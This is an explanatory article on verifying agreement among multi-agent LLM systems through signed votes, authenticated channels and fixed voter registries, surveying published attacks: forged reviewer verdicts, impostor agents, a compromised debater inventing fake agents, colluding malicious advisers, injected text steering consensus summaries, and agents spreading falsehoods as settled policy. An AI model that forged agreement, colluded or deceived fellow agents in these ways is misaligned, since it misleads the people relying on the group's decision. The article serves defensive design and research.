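# Authenticating agreement among AI agents with signed votes and verified channels

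## What it means for AI agents to agree, and how a channel can be authenticated

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that runs it, gives it tools and passes its messages. Developers increasingly put several agents on one job, so that one plans, another writes code and others check the result. Such a group eventually has to make a joint decision, and the person or program that acts on it needs evidence that the agents agreed. Usually that evidence is a sentence in a conversation log. Cryptography and distributed computing offer another kind of evidence. Each agent sends its vote over a channel that authenticates the sender, and ordinary code counts the votes.

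For example, suppose four reviewing agents, A, B, C and D, examine every software update before customers receive it. A release agent, R, holds the credentials to publish. At most one reviewer is faulty, which could mean anything from crashing to deliberately lying, and nobody knows in advance which one. R's model reads the shared transcript of the review, which contains the line "all reviewers approve" near the end.

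R's model receives the same words regardless of how the line originated. The line may be true. It may also be C's summary of a discussion in which D never spoke, or D may have written it before A had opened the files. It may come from the update's own release notes, which B quoted while reviewing them, or someone with network access may have inserted it on the way to R.

### How agents exchange messages

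The shared transcript is a normal design. *GroupChat*, part of the documentation for the multi-agent framework AG2, describes a design in which all agents contribute to one conversation thread, and a manager picks the next speaker, receives its message and broadcasts it to the others. Microsoft's *Use group chat orchestration* recommends the pattern for "maker-checker" loops, in which agents take turns creating and reviewing, and lists being able to audit the single thread afterwards as an advantage.

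Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google introduced, lets agents built by different teams exchange messages. The Agentic AI Foundation describes an A2A message as made up of parts, each of which is text, raw bytes, a web address or structured data. A sample request in Ghumare's *A2A v1.0* (2026) contains a role ("user"), a message identifier and one text part asking for a driving route. The sender's access token is in a header of the web request that carries the message. The receiving agent's runtime, the ordinary software around the model, can check that token, and the model receives the text about the route.

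An agent's runtime can identify which connection delivered a message and which credential came with it. The model receives only what the runtime writes into its input, where the sender's name is typically just more text. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, finds the same gap with tools, whose output software typically feeds back into the model's context without explicitly marking how far to trust it. According to Chu, trust between agents depends on role or rank, so a message that appears to come from a reviewer is given the weight of a reviewer's message.

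### Why a model cannot tell a vote from a quotation

A language model takes in a single sequence of tokens (word fragments). Special markers divide the sequence into roles such as system, user and tool output, and training teaches the model to give some roles more authority than others. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models distinguish these roles. They wrapped identical passages of web text in the markers of five different roles and trained a simple classifier to predict the role from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the markers' effect on the activations.

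They then applied it to a conversation about gardening. With the correct markers in place, the classifier gave the model's own reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. The figure was 83% when they removed every marker and 85% when they marked the whole conversation as user text. The text's style determined the result, and the markers hardly affected it. Simply stating "the following is user text" also shifted the result. The detailed case study used gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model. Newer models may do better, but the researchers report similar findings on other models and show that the measured confusion predicts which attacks succeed.

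There is a more general reason to expect the problem to last. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argues that a model has no inherent distinction between data and instructions, because it only predicts the next token from the text so far. Developers can train a model to prefer one kind of text over another, which helps, but the underlying technology still lacks the distinction.

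Prompt injection exploits this by placing text in a model's input so that the model treats it as an instruction or as trusted information. In David C's example, a job applicant hides a line in a CV telling the screening model to approve the candidate. This is an indirect injection because the applicant never touches the screening system. For the release decision, false information matters as much as injected instructions. "All reviewers approve" is a false report, not a command, so a filter that looks for suspicious commands is unlikely to stop it.

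Telephone networks once had a similar problem, because control signals shared the line with the voice and callers could whistle commands to the switch. Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes how a new signalling system in the 1980s stopped this by moving the commands to a separate channel. If David C is right, nobody can make the same separation inside a language model, but counting votes does not require a language model. R's runtime can collect the four votes through a channel separate from the transcript, so that the line "all reviewers approve" has no effect on the count, whoever wrote it. David C likewise advises constraining what the system can do with deterministic safeguards outside the model.

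### What computer scientists mean by consensus

In everyday speech a consensus is a general feeling in the room. In distributed computing it is a property of a procedure. Each participant starts with a proposed value and ends by deciding on one, and it may decide only once. Call a participant correct if it follows the procedure throughout. The procedure solves consensus if three things hold:

- Agreement: no two correct participants decide on different values.
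- Validity: if all correct participants propose the same value, that value is the one they decide.
- Termination: every correct participant eventually decides.

Each condition rules out a trivial way of satisfying the others. Validity excludes a procedure that always outputs "approve", which gives perfect agreement and always finishes but ignores the reviewers. Termination excludes a procedure that avoids disagreement by waiting forever. Authors define validity differently. A stronger version requires that a correct participant proposed the decided value, which matters when there are more than two options.

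Faulty agents make agreement difficult. An agent that only crashes is fairly easy to handle, but a Byzantine agent may do anything, including lying and colluding. It can also equivocate, as when D tells A that it approves the update but tells B that it rejects it. A and B then honestly disagree about how D voted. Four reviewers are the fewest that can tolerate one Byzantine agent under the standard requirement, n ≥ 3f + 1, where n is the number of agents and f is the number that are Byzantine. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (Xu et al., 2026) adopts this requirement for committees of language-model agents, and also assumes authenticated channels between agents and unforgeable signatures.

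Termination is the hardest of the three to guarantee. Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson proved in 1985 that if messages can take arbitrarily long, no deterministic procedure can guarantee consensus when even one participant may crash. Practical systems therefore assume that the network delivers messages promptly at least some of the time, or they use randomness. R faces a simpler version of this problem, since one silent reviewer could block every release if R required responses from all four.

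None of the three conditions requires the decision to be good. If A, B and C all propose to approve an update that deletes customers' files, validity requires them to approve it.

### Hashes, authentication codes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function H turns a file of any size into a short fixed-length string, called the hash. The same bytes always give the same hash, and finding two different files with the same hash is computationally infeasible, so the hash of an update can be used as a name for exactly those bytes. The hash doesn't identify the sender, because anyone can compute it. An attacker who replaces the file can also replace the hash sent with it.

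A message authentication code (MAC) adds a secret key k that only A and R have. A sends the message m with a tag t = MAC(k, m). R computes MAC(k, m) and compares the result with t. If they match, someone with the key made the tag for this exact message, and since R did not make it, the message came from A.

That last step works only for R. Suppose the update goes wrong and an auditor asks R to prove that A approved it. R produces m and t. The auditor needs the key to check the tag, but R also has the key and could have made the tag at any time. The auditor therefore cannot tell whether A voted or R forged the vote. A better tag algorithm would not fix this, because making a tag and checking it require the same secret.

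A digital signature separates the two abilities. A's runtime generates a pair of keys, a private key sk that it keeps and a public key pk that it gives out. Signing computes σ = Sign(sk, m), and anyone who has the public key can run Verify(pk, m, σ), which returns accept or reject. The standard security requirement is severe. The attacker knows pk and may even obtain signatures on any messages it likes; let Q be the set of those messages. It must still have almost no chance of producing a valid signature on a message outside the set:

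Pr[Verify(pk, m, σ) = accept and m ∉ Q] ≤ negl(λ)

Here λ is the security parameter, roughly the key length, and "negl" is a quantity that shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in λ. This solves the auditor's problem, because R can hand over A's signed message and the auditor can check it with A's public key. R could not have signed the message itself, because it has only ever had A's public key.

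The difference also matters when one agent relays another's vote. Suppose A passes B's vote to R. If B protected the vote with a key it shares with A, R has to trust A's report of what B said. If B signed the vote, R can check the signature directly and does not need to trust A. The older literature on consensus calls the first case an oral message and the second a written message. A written transcript in which agents report one another's views is oral in this sense.

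An authenticated channel is a path on which the receiver can verify cryptographically who sent a message and that nobody altered it. Either tool can provide one. Mutual TLS, the form of the web's standard encryption in which both ends present certificates, gives R good assurance that it is connected to B. But after the opening handshake the two ends protect their traffic with shared keys, so R can't prove to an auditor how B voted unless B also signs the vote.

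Two conditions apply in every case. First, R must get each reviewer's public key from a source it already trusts, because a message that comes with its own key shows only that some key signed it. Second, the checking must stay in the runtime. If R's software verifies four signatures and then writes "signatures valid" into the transcript for the model to consider, the result is just text that an attacker could also write.

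### Who sent it, what they endorsed, and whether it is right

Suppose R's runtime holds a message with a valid signature from B. We can then ask who sent the message, what exactly B endorsed, and whether B was right.

The signature almost answers the first question. It identifies a key, but someone must already have decided that the key belongs to a reviewer. Ghumare makes this point about A2A's Agent Cards, the files in which agents advertise what they do and where to reach them. A valid signature shows that the card is intact, but the reader must decide separately whether to trust the organisation behind the key.

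The answer to the second question is only as precise as the signed message, because B has endorsed only what that message contains, not what its colleagues assume it meant. If B signed the single word "approve", anyone can later attach that signature to a different update and it will still verify. If B signed a record containing the hash of this update, the approval covers only this update. The same applies to reasons. Xu and colleagues point out that when a group certifies only its verdict, two rounds that reach the same verdict on incompatible grounds leave identical records.

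Authentication does not resolve the third. Ghosh (2026), in *PCM*, describes an agent that asks another to refund $120 and says the refund tests passed. Authenticating the channel proves who is asking but not whether the claim is true, since a lying agent "signs its own lie". Ghosh ran 712 false messages of this general kind through models of six deployed protocols, several of which check signatures, and each model accepted between 504 and all 712. Ghosh also designed the protocol that scores best on this benchmark, so the ranking deserves some caution. The other protocols' weakness is hardly surprising, though, because a signature check uses a key, a message and a signature, and none of these shows whether any tests passed.

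Xu and colleagues make the same distinction more finely, with four levels instead of the three questions used here. They distinguish whether the agents endorsed the same bytes, whether the certificate is valid, whether the agents meant similar things, and whether the verdict is correct.

### The attackers

How much the signed votes protect R depends on who is trying to get the update released.

The weakest attacker is an outsider with no credentials or network access, who can only write text that some agent will later read, such as a source code comment or a bug report. This attacker can try to forge the agreement by planting "all reviewers approve" where it will end up in R's transcript, but that fails once R acts on counted votes. The attacker can also try to persuade a reviewer to approve, and signatures don't prevent that.

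A party on the network is stronger. Cryptographers usually assume that this attacker carries every message and can read, drop, delay, repeat or redirect any of them. It cannot alter a signed vote without detection or forge one from B, but it can replay B's old vote unless something in the vote ties it to the present decision. It can also refuse to deliver a vote, so that R receives nothing. The attacker can interfere earlier too, while agents are finding each other. Ghumare describes "shadowing", in which a forged Agent Card copies a trusted one and changes only the address to which work should go. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) give spoofed messages between agents their own entry in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, a list of leading risks that the security organisation OWASP published in December 2025. They write that such messages have misdirected whole clusters of agents,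 but they attach no named incident to this entry, although they do to most of the others.

An honest reviewer can also be hijacked. B has a proper key, but it reads a file containing an injection that its model follows. The model then produces an approval, B's runtime signs it, and every check that R performs succeeds. Chu states the general point that a defence that examines only one layer of a system cannot detect an attack that leaves no trace in that layer. This is nearly true by definition, but designers do forget it. If B's runtime holds the key and the model cannot reach it, the runtime can still refuse to sign two conflicting votes on one update, even when the model has been hijacked. The worse danger is that A and C read the same file, because one injection may then hijack all three reviewers and break the assumption of at most one fault.

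The last case is a malicious agent with valid credentials. Its operator may be dishonest, someone may have stolen its key, or the model itself may pursue goals that its operator did not intend. OWASP's list has an entry for rogue agents, which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes as compromised or misaligned agents that act maliciously while appearing legitimate. If D is such an agent, its runtime offers no protection, because D's controller runs it. D can sign conflicting votes and send them to different colleagues. It can also read the honest votes before choosing its own. Xu and colleagues call an agent that does this a rushing adversary and treat it as their worst case. D's signatures are all genuine, so R has to rely on D having only one of the four votes and on the other three reviewers having judged the update properly.

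## How agreement reported in message text is manipulated

The line "all reviewers approve" in R's transcript can mislead R in several ways. One reviewer may have invented the others' approval. Or all four may have approved because one of them passed a falsehood to the rest or posed as several reviewers at once. Since 2025 researchers have tested such attacks on groups of agents working together, usually by planting one or more bad agents and measuring how often the group answers wrongly. Most of the experiments are small and several used inexpensive models, so the designs that failed deserve more attention than the exact percentages.

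### Claims that others agreed

An agent can report an agreement that never took place, even when no attacker is involved. In *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) examined 147 logs of agents working on two benchmarks, GAIA (questions for a general assistant) and SWE-bench Lite (repairs to real software). Human annotators had marked 836 errors in these logs. In one log, an agent reports the findings of an internal investigation by its search agent, but the search agent never ran. If C writes "B has been through the payment code and is happy with it", R's model has similarly little evidence that B reviewed the code or approved it.

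The researchers use the name "consensus poisoning" for a broader pattern, in which the coordinating agent takes a single answer as the group's result without checking it against any other. They found it in 78 of the 147 logs. The name overstates the finding, because none of these failures involved an attacker, and the SWE-bench runs had only one agent and so no consensus to poison. In the example they print, the coordinator planned four searches, ran none of them and answered from memory. In each of the 78 logs, one unchecked assertion became the final answer. An attacker would need the coordinator to accept an answer unchecked in this way, but we can't tell from the count whether an attack would succeed.

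Bappy and colleagues built a pipeline of ten agents, in which an orchestrator hands out the work, a planner divides it up, and a Reviewer and a Critic check the results. Their attack inserted false plans and fake verdicts from the Reviewer and the Critic, which makes it the closest experiment to the forged line in R's transcript. It succeeded in 79% to 83% of runs, depending on which model ran the agents (GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Kimi K2.5). The researchers counted a success whenever the orchestrator committed to the result without verifying it, a criterion that is easy to meet because the pipeline gives the orchestrator no good way to verify. But accuracy also fell well below the 80% that the pipeline reached without an attack, and the pipeline recovered in no more than 22% of runs under any of the four attacks they tried.

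Another of the four attacks replaces the agent instead of its verdict. According to the study, current frameworks identify an agent by its place in the workflow, so when a call fails and the orchestrator retries it, whatever process answers at that place counts as the agent. Impostors that exploited this succeeded 76% to 78% of the time, although later review stages caught some of what they sent.

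Bappy and colleagues conclude that the design of the pipeline, not the model, decides whether such attacks succeed, but their measurements support a weaker claim. Changing the attack affected the success rate more than changing the model did, although every attack succeeded less often against Claude Sonnet 4.5 than against GPT-5-mini. Part of their argument is a formula that sets the success rate equal to the probability that a message fails a boundary check. The formula has no term for the model, but models write the messages, so that probability depends on the model. The paper also describes prompt injection through web pages as its most effective attack, even though its success rates, 61% to 72%, were the lowest of the four attacks, so either the description or the numbers need correcting.

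Signed votes stop both the forged verdict and the impostor. R's runtime looks for a vote that verifies under B's public key. C cannot produce one by writing about B, and an impostor answering in B's place cannot produce one unless it has stolen B's key. Bappy and colleagues recommend much the same remedy, combining cryptographic credentials for identity with a quorum before the group commits to a plan, but they did not test it. Without credentials, a name is only text, as with the agents in a 2026 report that identified themselves only by their own posts on a public wiki. Those posts give a reader no more to check than C's sentence gives R.

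### Falsehoods presented as settled

Suppose D has a valid key and signs everything it sends. During the review, it falsely tells the others that minor updates skip the data-migration test by convention. A, B and C believe D, skip the test and cast genuine votes to approve, which R counts correctly.

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the Mole?*, measured how much damage such manipulation does. They planted one malicious agent in teams built on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. In a tactic they call fake injection, the agent presents false information as established knowledge or expert consensus. In their example, it recommends a software library that doesn't exist, the team adopts it without checking, and the program fails. They made the agent malicious with a prompt alone, without training it to deceive.

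The researchers organised the teams in three ways. In one, peers discussed the problem and voted. In another, a coordinator assigned the work and collected the results. The third had layers, with a planner at the top and a validator at the bottom. Each team answered 100 questions per task. The table shows the percentage of correct answers without the malicious agent and then with it.

| Task | Peers discuss and vote | Coordinator | Layers |
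|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code (HumanEval) | 84 → 55 | 72 → 61 | 76 → 66 |
| Writing biographies | 70 → 45 | 63 → 52 | 64 → 53 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 96 → 67 | 93 → 84 | 94 → 73 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 85 → 76 | 76 → 70 | 84 → 76 |

Teams that decide by voting lost the most. The voters were misled during the discussion and nobody forged a vote, so signatures would have made no difference. Having a coordinator limited the damage on all four tasks, probably because the malicious agent had less influence over what the others read. That protection would disappear if the malicious agent were the coordinator.

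How much the appeal to consensus contributed is harder to determine. In the same study, the voting teams' coding score fell even further, to 51%, when the malicious agent used another tactic, gradually shifting the discussion to a slightly different problem. The accuracy tests also have no condition in which the agent states the same falsehood without claiming that everyone already accepts it.

### An early error that everyone repeats

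The same group came close to making that comparison a year later. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) inserted a single false claim into the messages of agent teams built with six widely used frameworks, varied its wording, and checked whether each team's final product relied on it.

When stated plainly, the claim almost never reached the final product. The one large exception was the MetaGPT framework on logic and calculation problems, where it succeeded in 47% of runs. When the researchers presented the claim as company policy or as verified by an administrator, it reached the final product in 85% to 100% of runs in five of the six frameworks. Citing an invented security emergency worked nearly as well. In the sixth framework, CrewAI, the claim succeeded less often, in 32% to 52% of runs across both wordings. Presentation therefore matters a great deal, but these wordings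 appeal to authority and urgency, and an appeal to consensus might work better or worse.

What happens next depends on who reads whom. Once B has accepted the claim, B repeats it, and A may then read it from B, C and D. Xie and colleagues describe the spread with a model borrowed from the study of contagion. Let s_i(t) be the probability that agent i has adopted the error by round t. Let β be the chance that one message containing the error convinces the agent that reads it, and δ the chance that an agent drops the error again in a given round. Then

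s_i(t+1) = (1 − δ) s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t)) · [1 − ∏_j (1 − β s_j(t))]

where the product runs over all agents j whose messages agent i reads. The square bracket is the probability that at least one of those messages convinces agent i.

For teams in which everyone reads everyone, the best fit had β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025. A single colleague who repeats the error therefore convinces A 37% of the time. If B, C and D all repeat it in the same round, the chance is 1 − 0.63³, or about 75%. The formula treats their messages as three independent attempts, even if all three took the claim from the same line in the release notes. A careful reader would count those messages as one piece of evidence. The fitted curves follow the observed spread closely, which suggests that the agents did not count them that way, although a curve with two adjustable numbers can fit for other reasons.

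The model also implies that an error held by few agents will grow if βρ > δ, where ρ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that records who reads whom. When four agents each read the other three, ρ = 3, so with the fitted values βρ is 1.11 and δ is 0.025. The researchers call this a heuristic for early analysis, not a calibrated prediction. That seems right, but βρ exceeds δ by so much that precision hardly matters here.

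They also tested how an error spreads through the six frameworks without an attacker. They gave the starting agent instructions that included a plausible but outdated notice about moving to a new data source. In five frameworks, every agent had adopted the error by the end, including in teams with a reviewer or quality-assurance role. Because instructions carry more authority than another agent's mistake, an error that an agent makes on its own might well die out more often.

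How far an error spread also depended on where it began. In the two frameworks built around a coordinator, an error that began with the coordinator spread to the whole team, while one that began with an ordinary worker reached 9.7% in one framework and 15.9% in the other. R's transcript has a coordinator of this kind if one agent summarises the discussion for everyone else.

Asking agents to be more careful did little. When the researchers presented the claim as policy or as an emergency and had each agent review its own output before sending it, between 1% and 19% of runs ended without the error, depending on the framework and the wording. They also report that moving a correction from the second step to the sixth raised the number of "polluted" rounds from 1.0 to 3.9. That measure counts the rounds spoiled before the correction, so it was almost bound to rise. It is still unclear whether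 late corrections also fail more often.

Authentication would change little here. B, C and D send real messages under their own names, and each believes what it writes. If they sign those messages, an auditor can trace the error to the agent that introduced it. But A can't tell from the signatures that all three are repeating one source, or that the warning "unverified" disappeared along the way.

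### A majority that exists only in the text

In a multi-agent debate, several agents answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own over a few rounds. This can improve accuracy, but only because language models will defer to one another. *MAD-Spear* (Cui and Du, 2025) exploited this deference by compromising one of four agents with an injected instruction. That agent then wrote a message that appeared to contain answers from several agents. Each answer had the label that the debate software normally puts before another agent's contribution, and each confidently gave the same wrong result.

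Distributed-systems researchers call this a Sybil attack, in which one party acts under many identities. Normally the attacker has to register the extra identities or connect extra machines, but here typing the identities was enough.

On two sets of mathematical word problems, the attacked groups gave wrong answers 57% of the time on average, up from 0% without an attack and 7% under an older attack used for comparison. On the harder set, accuracy fell from 100% to 27%. On questions about logical fallacies, it fell from 87% to 47%. The attack still caused heavy damage when one agent in six was compromised instead of one in four. The exact figures for the main tests are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests that the test sets were small. Differences of a few points therefore mean nothing, but the 73-point drop on the harder word problems is too large to dismiss.

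In Cui and Du's experiment, three honest agents faced one compromised agent, which invented two more. If the honest agents all started with the right answer, the sides were tied, yet the honest agents still gave way. This doesn't quite fit Cui and Du's explanation that the false agents outnumber the honest ones. The false message also described the invented agents as unusually capable and widely recognised, which may have mattered as much as their number.

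Cui and Du read the written reasoning of agents they had not compromised. They noticed that when other agents disagreed, reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer, relied more on their own first answer, while conventional models were more inclined to follow the others. Relying on the first answer helps an agent resist this attack, but it would hurt an agent whose first answer was wrong, and debate is meant to correct such answers.

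R's runtime would count only one vote from the compromised agent, however many colleagues that agent invents, because invented agents have no keys. But A and B read the false message with their models before they vote, and if it persuades them, they will sign the wrong answer themselves. The software that assembles their input can reduce this danger by labelling each message with its verified sender and removing any sender labels that the agents typed. Some danger remains because models may give such labels little weight, as Ye and colleagues found with role markers.

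### Advisers who collude

An attacker who controls enough real agents doesn't need to invent fake ones. In *Many-to-One Adversarial Consensus*, Bashir, Han and Shamszaman (2025) gave an AI doctor four assistant agents, all malicious. The assistants recommended the same wrong treatment and vaguely cited updated protocols to support it. In one example, the patient has high blood pressure and the reference answer is lisinopril, but the assistants recommend hydroxyzine, an antihistamine. The doctor, instructed to respect the majority, acknowledges that the guidelines mention lisinopril but prescribes hydroxyzine.

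The main test used 50 clinical questions and the model LLaMA-3.3-70B. The attack succeeded every time against a version of the doctor scripted to adopt the assistants' answer whenever more than three of them agreed. It succeeded on 98% of questions against a doctor told to respect the majority, and on the same share against one told to reason independently.

That last figure is less alarming than it looks because the researchers counted any departure from the reference prescription as a successful attack, including a different dose or frequency, and the independent doctor often named the right drug with the wrong dose. They report no results with honest assistants or with no assistants, so the study can't show how many of these errors the collusion caused. The independent doctor may simply have been bad at doses, since in a preliminary test on single questions it failed with two malicious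 assistants just as it did with four or six, whereas the other doctors failed only with four or more.

The scripted doctor's 100% follows from its script, so it's hardly an experimental finding either, but it's the most instructive result for R. The doctor counts votes, and it treats four dishonest assistants the way R's runtime would treat four valid signatures from dishonest reviewers. Cryptography can't correct this, because nobody impersonated anyone or altered a message. Counting protects R only while at most one of the four reviewers is malicious.

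Bashir and colleagues also added a verifier, an agent outside the group that compared the doctor's prescription with medical guidelines and could overrule it. Attack success fell to zero, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because they gave the verifier the reference answers they used for scoring. Still, an attacker who controls every adviser gains little if the decision also depends on something the advisers can't change.

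### Injected text that steers the consensus statement

Some systems give everyone's opinion to one model and ask it to write down what the group agrees on, unlike the cases so far, in which several agents arrive at an answer. R might do this with the four reviews. Researchers have also proposed using this method to find common ground among citizens on public policy. Every participant must supply text for the model to summarise, so any of them can attempt an injection.

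Gudiño, Contet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Prompt Injection Vulnerability of Consensus Generating Applications in Digital Democracy*. They used groups of three to six opinions on questions such as the minimum wage, which people in the UK had written for an earlier experiment. In each group, they replaced one opinion with text that tried to manipulate the model writing the consensus statement, for example by ordering it to disregard the other participants or by citing invented statistics. Three small models wrote the statements: LLaMA 3.1 8B, GPT-4.1 Nano and Apertus 8B. A separate classifier judged whether each statement agreed with the policy, disagreed with it or was ambiguous.

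The researchers counted an attack as successful if the statement's position differed from the one the same model produced without the injection. To avoid counting the model's ordinary mistakes as successful attacks, they kept only cases in which the model had originally matched the majority of participants. For LLaMA 3.1 8B, between 26% and 39% of attacks succeeded in most policy areas. Across the models, direct orders and assertions that no agreement was possible were the most effective, with success rates of 35% to 52%, compared with 25% to 32% for emotional appeals and false statistics. The researchers repeated the test with statements by candidates in Swiss elections, and a single injection still changed some results in groups of more than 30.

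The injected text replaced a real opinion, so the success rates combine the effect of the injection with the effect of losing that opinion. If a group of five splits three to two and the attacker overwrites one of the three, the remaining opinions are tied, and a correct report of the tie counts as a successful attack. Some of the successes are probably of this kind. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026), a doctoral thesis with a later version of the study, reports that the models are especially vulnerable when agreement and disagreement are finely balanced, which one would expect from either effect.

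The defence in the 2025 version has three stages. First, a detector deletes opinions that contain injections; it caught 99.3% of the injected texts and flagged none of the real opinions. Software then reduces each remaining opinion to a position (agree, disagree or ambiguous) and a short list of reasons. Finally, reinforcement learning trains the model that writes the statement to follow the majority. With all three stages, attack success fell to between 0% and 1.9%. These figures exclude ambiguous statements, and the researchers acknowledge that including them makes the figures much higher. They also expect attackers to adapt to any detector they can study.

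The middle stage is the most relevant to R. Once the software has reduced every opinion to a position, ordinary code could count the positions. Gudiño and colleagues train a model to follow the majority rule because untrained models do the arithmetic badly. If a system needs well-written prose as well as a decision, a simpler design would use code for the counting and the model only for the prose. The count would still depend on a classifier reading each opinion correctly, unless participants stated their own positions by voting.

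The thesis extends the comparison to seven models in a chapter titled "Reasoning Enhances Robustness to Prompt Injection in LLM-Based Consensus". The reasoning is mainly in the defence, where a reasoning model detects the injections and LLaMA 3.1 8B is trained to apply the majority rule to what remains. Gudiño-Rosero reports that this combination substantially reduces failures and outperforms the best alternatives, against attacks that the thesis describes as not sophisticated. This is consistent with what Cui and Du noticed about stubborn reasoning models in debates. These results do not show that R would be safe if a reasoning model read the transcript, because neither group tested attackers who had designed their texts to defeat such a model.

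### What sender authentication changes

In the comparison below, we assume that R's runtime accepts a vote only if its signature verifies under an enrolled reviewer's key, counts each reviewer once, and ignores anything in the transcript about votes.

| Route | Effect of sender authentication | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An agent claims that others agreed | Closes it | R needs each reviewer's own signed vote, and nobody can produce one by describing it. |
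| An impostor answers in another agent's place | Closes it | The impostor can't sign as the reviewer unless it has stolen the key or taken over the runtime that holds it. |
| One agent poses as several | Narrows it | Invented reviewers have no keys and add nothing to the count, but their "answers" can still persuade real reviewers during the discussion. |
| Injected text steers the model that writes the consensus statement | Narrows it | Code counts the votes, so the injection can't change the total. It can still distort the written summary, or persuade a reviewer who reads it before voting. |
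| An agent presents a falsehood as settled | Leaves it open | The signature shows who made the claim and has no bearing on whether it is true. |
| An early error spreads by repetition | Leaves it open | Real agents repeat the error in real messages. Signed messages only help an auditor find where it started. |
| Several enrolled agents collude | Leaves it open | Every vote is valid. R is safe only if the colluders are too few to decide the result. |

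## Deciding who may vote: agent identities and signing keys

R can count signed votes only if it knows beforehand whose keys to accept, because anyone can generate a key pair in a fraction of a second.

### Why the list of voters has to be fixed

Suppose R accepted any agent that introduced itself with a public key, and published an update when more than two thirds of the registered agents approved it. A, B and C are honest and D is not. D's operator starts another copy of D's model, gives it a new name and key, and registers it. The three honest agents are now only 60% of the five voters, so the operator can block every update. If the operator starts six copies, it controls seven of the ten votes and can publish whatever it likes, even though every signature is genuine. The copies cost little, since each is another call to the same model under a different name.

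This is a Sybil attack, like the one in Cui and Du's debate experiment, but signatures do not stop it because the invented colleagues now have keys. Douceur introduced the term in *The Sybil Attack*, a paper on peer-to-peer networks. He distinguishes an entity, which does the computing, from an identity, the lasting name by which others know it. The hash of a public key makes a good identity in that nobody else can forge it and it stays the same across messages, but one entity may have more than one such hash.

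Without a trusted authority, R would have to test newcomers itself or rely on other agents to vouch for them. Douceur analysed both options in a setting that favours the defender, where every message arrives on time.

A useful test requires something that one entity could not do alone. R might send each newcomer a random value y and give it a short time to find values x and z such that hash(x | y | z) ends in n zero bits. The expected work doubles with each extra bit. However, R must make the puzzle easy enough for the weakest honest agent, so an attacker with ρ times that agent's computing power can pass as ρ agents. If the honest agent runs on a laptop and the attacker rents a data centre, ρ is very large. R must also test everyone at the same time, because otherwise the attacker can use the same machines to solve the puzzle under one name after another.

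Vouching has similar problems. If R admits any newcomer that q existing members recommend, then q colluding members can admit an unlimited number of invented agents. If the honest members test newcomers at different times, even a lone attacker with minimal resources can show a different identity to each group of q honest members. With twelve honest members and q = 3, it gets four identities. A system designed to survive faults in a third of its identities then survives faults in only a twelfth of its participants.

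Douceur concludes that a large distributed system needs a logically central authority to establish that different identities belong to different entities. Four reviewers inside one company avoid this problem only because the company is that authority. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that Douceur gives no method for the authority to do this, and that in practice someone has to check by hand. Manual checking is very expensive for an open network but takes only an afternoon for a committee of four.

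### Enrolling a reviewer

The registrar is whoever maintains the list of reviewers. The registrar should be a person, or a program that people control, because an agent that can add voters can win any vote. Enrolling B might go as follows.

1. The team responsible for B identifies itself to the registrar, which checks that the team does not already control another reviewer.
2. B's runtime generates a key pair, keeps the private key and sends the public key. The registrar replies with a random value, and the runtime signs it to show that it has the matching private key.
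3. The registrar writes an entry with B's name, owner, public key and expiry date, and states what B may vote on. B might be allowed to vote on releases of the payments app but not on changes to the list.
4. The registrar signs the complete list with a version number, and R's runtime loads it. The list fixes n, and with it the number of faults the committee can tolerate and the number of votes R needs.
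5. If someone steals B's key, or B starts behaving strangely, the registrar issues a new version of the list without that key.

The last step is the hardest to get right. An attacker who can delay messages can keep R using the old list, so R should refuse to count votes when its copy is too old. A thief with B's key can also backdate votes, so if R needs to know which of B's votes came before the theft, it must rely on its own record of when they arrived.

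If the registrar adds B's new key before removing the old one, R must treat both keys as B's, or B will have two votes. If the registrar removes B altogether, three reviewers remain. The committee needs four to tolerate one Byzantine reviewer, so it can't tolerate any until a replacement joins.

### SAGA

Researchers have built two systems that carry out most of these steps, but both control which agents may contact one another, not which may vote. *SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) describes a central registry called the Provider, where people register themselves and then their agents.

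A person proves their identity through an outside login service and obtains a certificate for their own signing key. To register an agent, the person generates its keys and signs a statement that links the agent's name, its device and network address, and its public keys. The Provider checks the signatures, checks that the name and address are unique, and signs the result. Anyone who interacts with the agent can then trace it to a human owner. An agent can't register other agents because registration requires a verified person.

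The owner also writes a contact policy, which sets how many times other agents may get permission to contact the owner's agent. When agent B wants to contact agent A, it asks the Provider, which checks A's policy, deducts one from B's allowance and gives B a one-time public key that A's owner uploaded earlier. B combines this key with its own private key, and A combines the matching one-time private key with B's public key, so both get the same secret through Diffie-Hellman key exchange. A uses the secret to encrypt a token that carries an expiry time and a maximum number of requests. B then attaches the token to its later messages to A without involving the Provider.

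This keeps the Provider from becoming a bottleneck, but it complicates revocation. Syros and colleagues write that a token stops working once the owner deactivates the agent that holds it. But the check they specify for each request covers only the token's recipient, expiry and quota, so a revoked agent might keep using its token until one of those limits stops it. R can avoid this problem by checking the current list whenever it counts votes.

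In tests, the protocol stopped seven of eight kinds of attacker. The eighth had a valid token and could misuse it until it expired. The protocol added 0.165 seconds to tasks that took the models 27 seconds or more.

Registering agents with SAGA does not limit each person to one vote. Syros and colleagues say that SAGA prevents Sybil attacks because each agent must have a unique identifier and register with the Provider. But their definitions allow a user to own several agents, so one person could correctly register ten reviewers and have ten votes. SAGA does link each agent to its owner, which R could use to allow one vote per owner. An agent that copies itself without registering the copy gains no extra votes, because the copy has the same keys and R counts each enrolled reviewer once.

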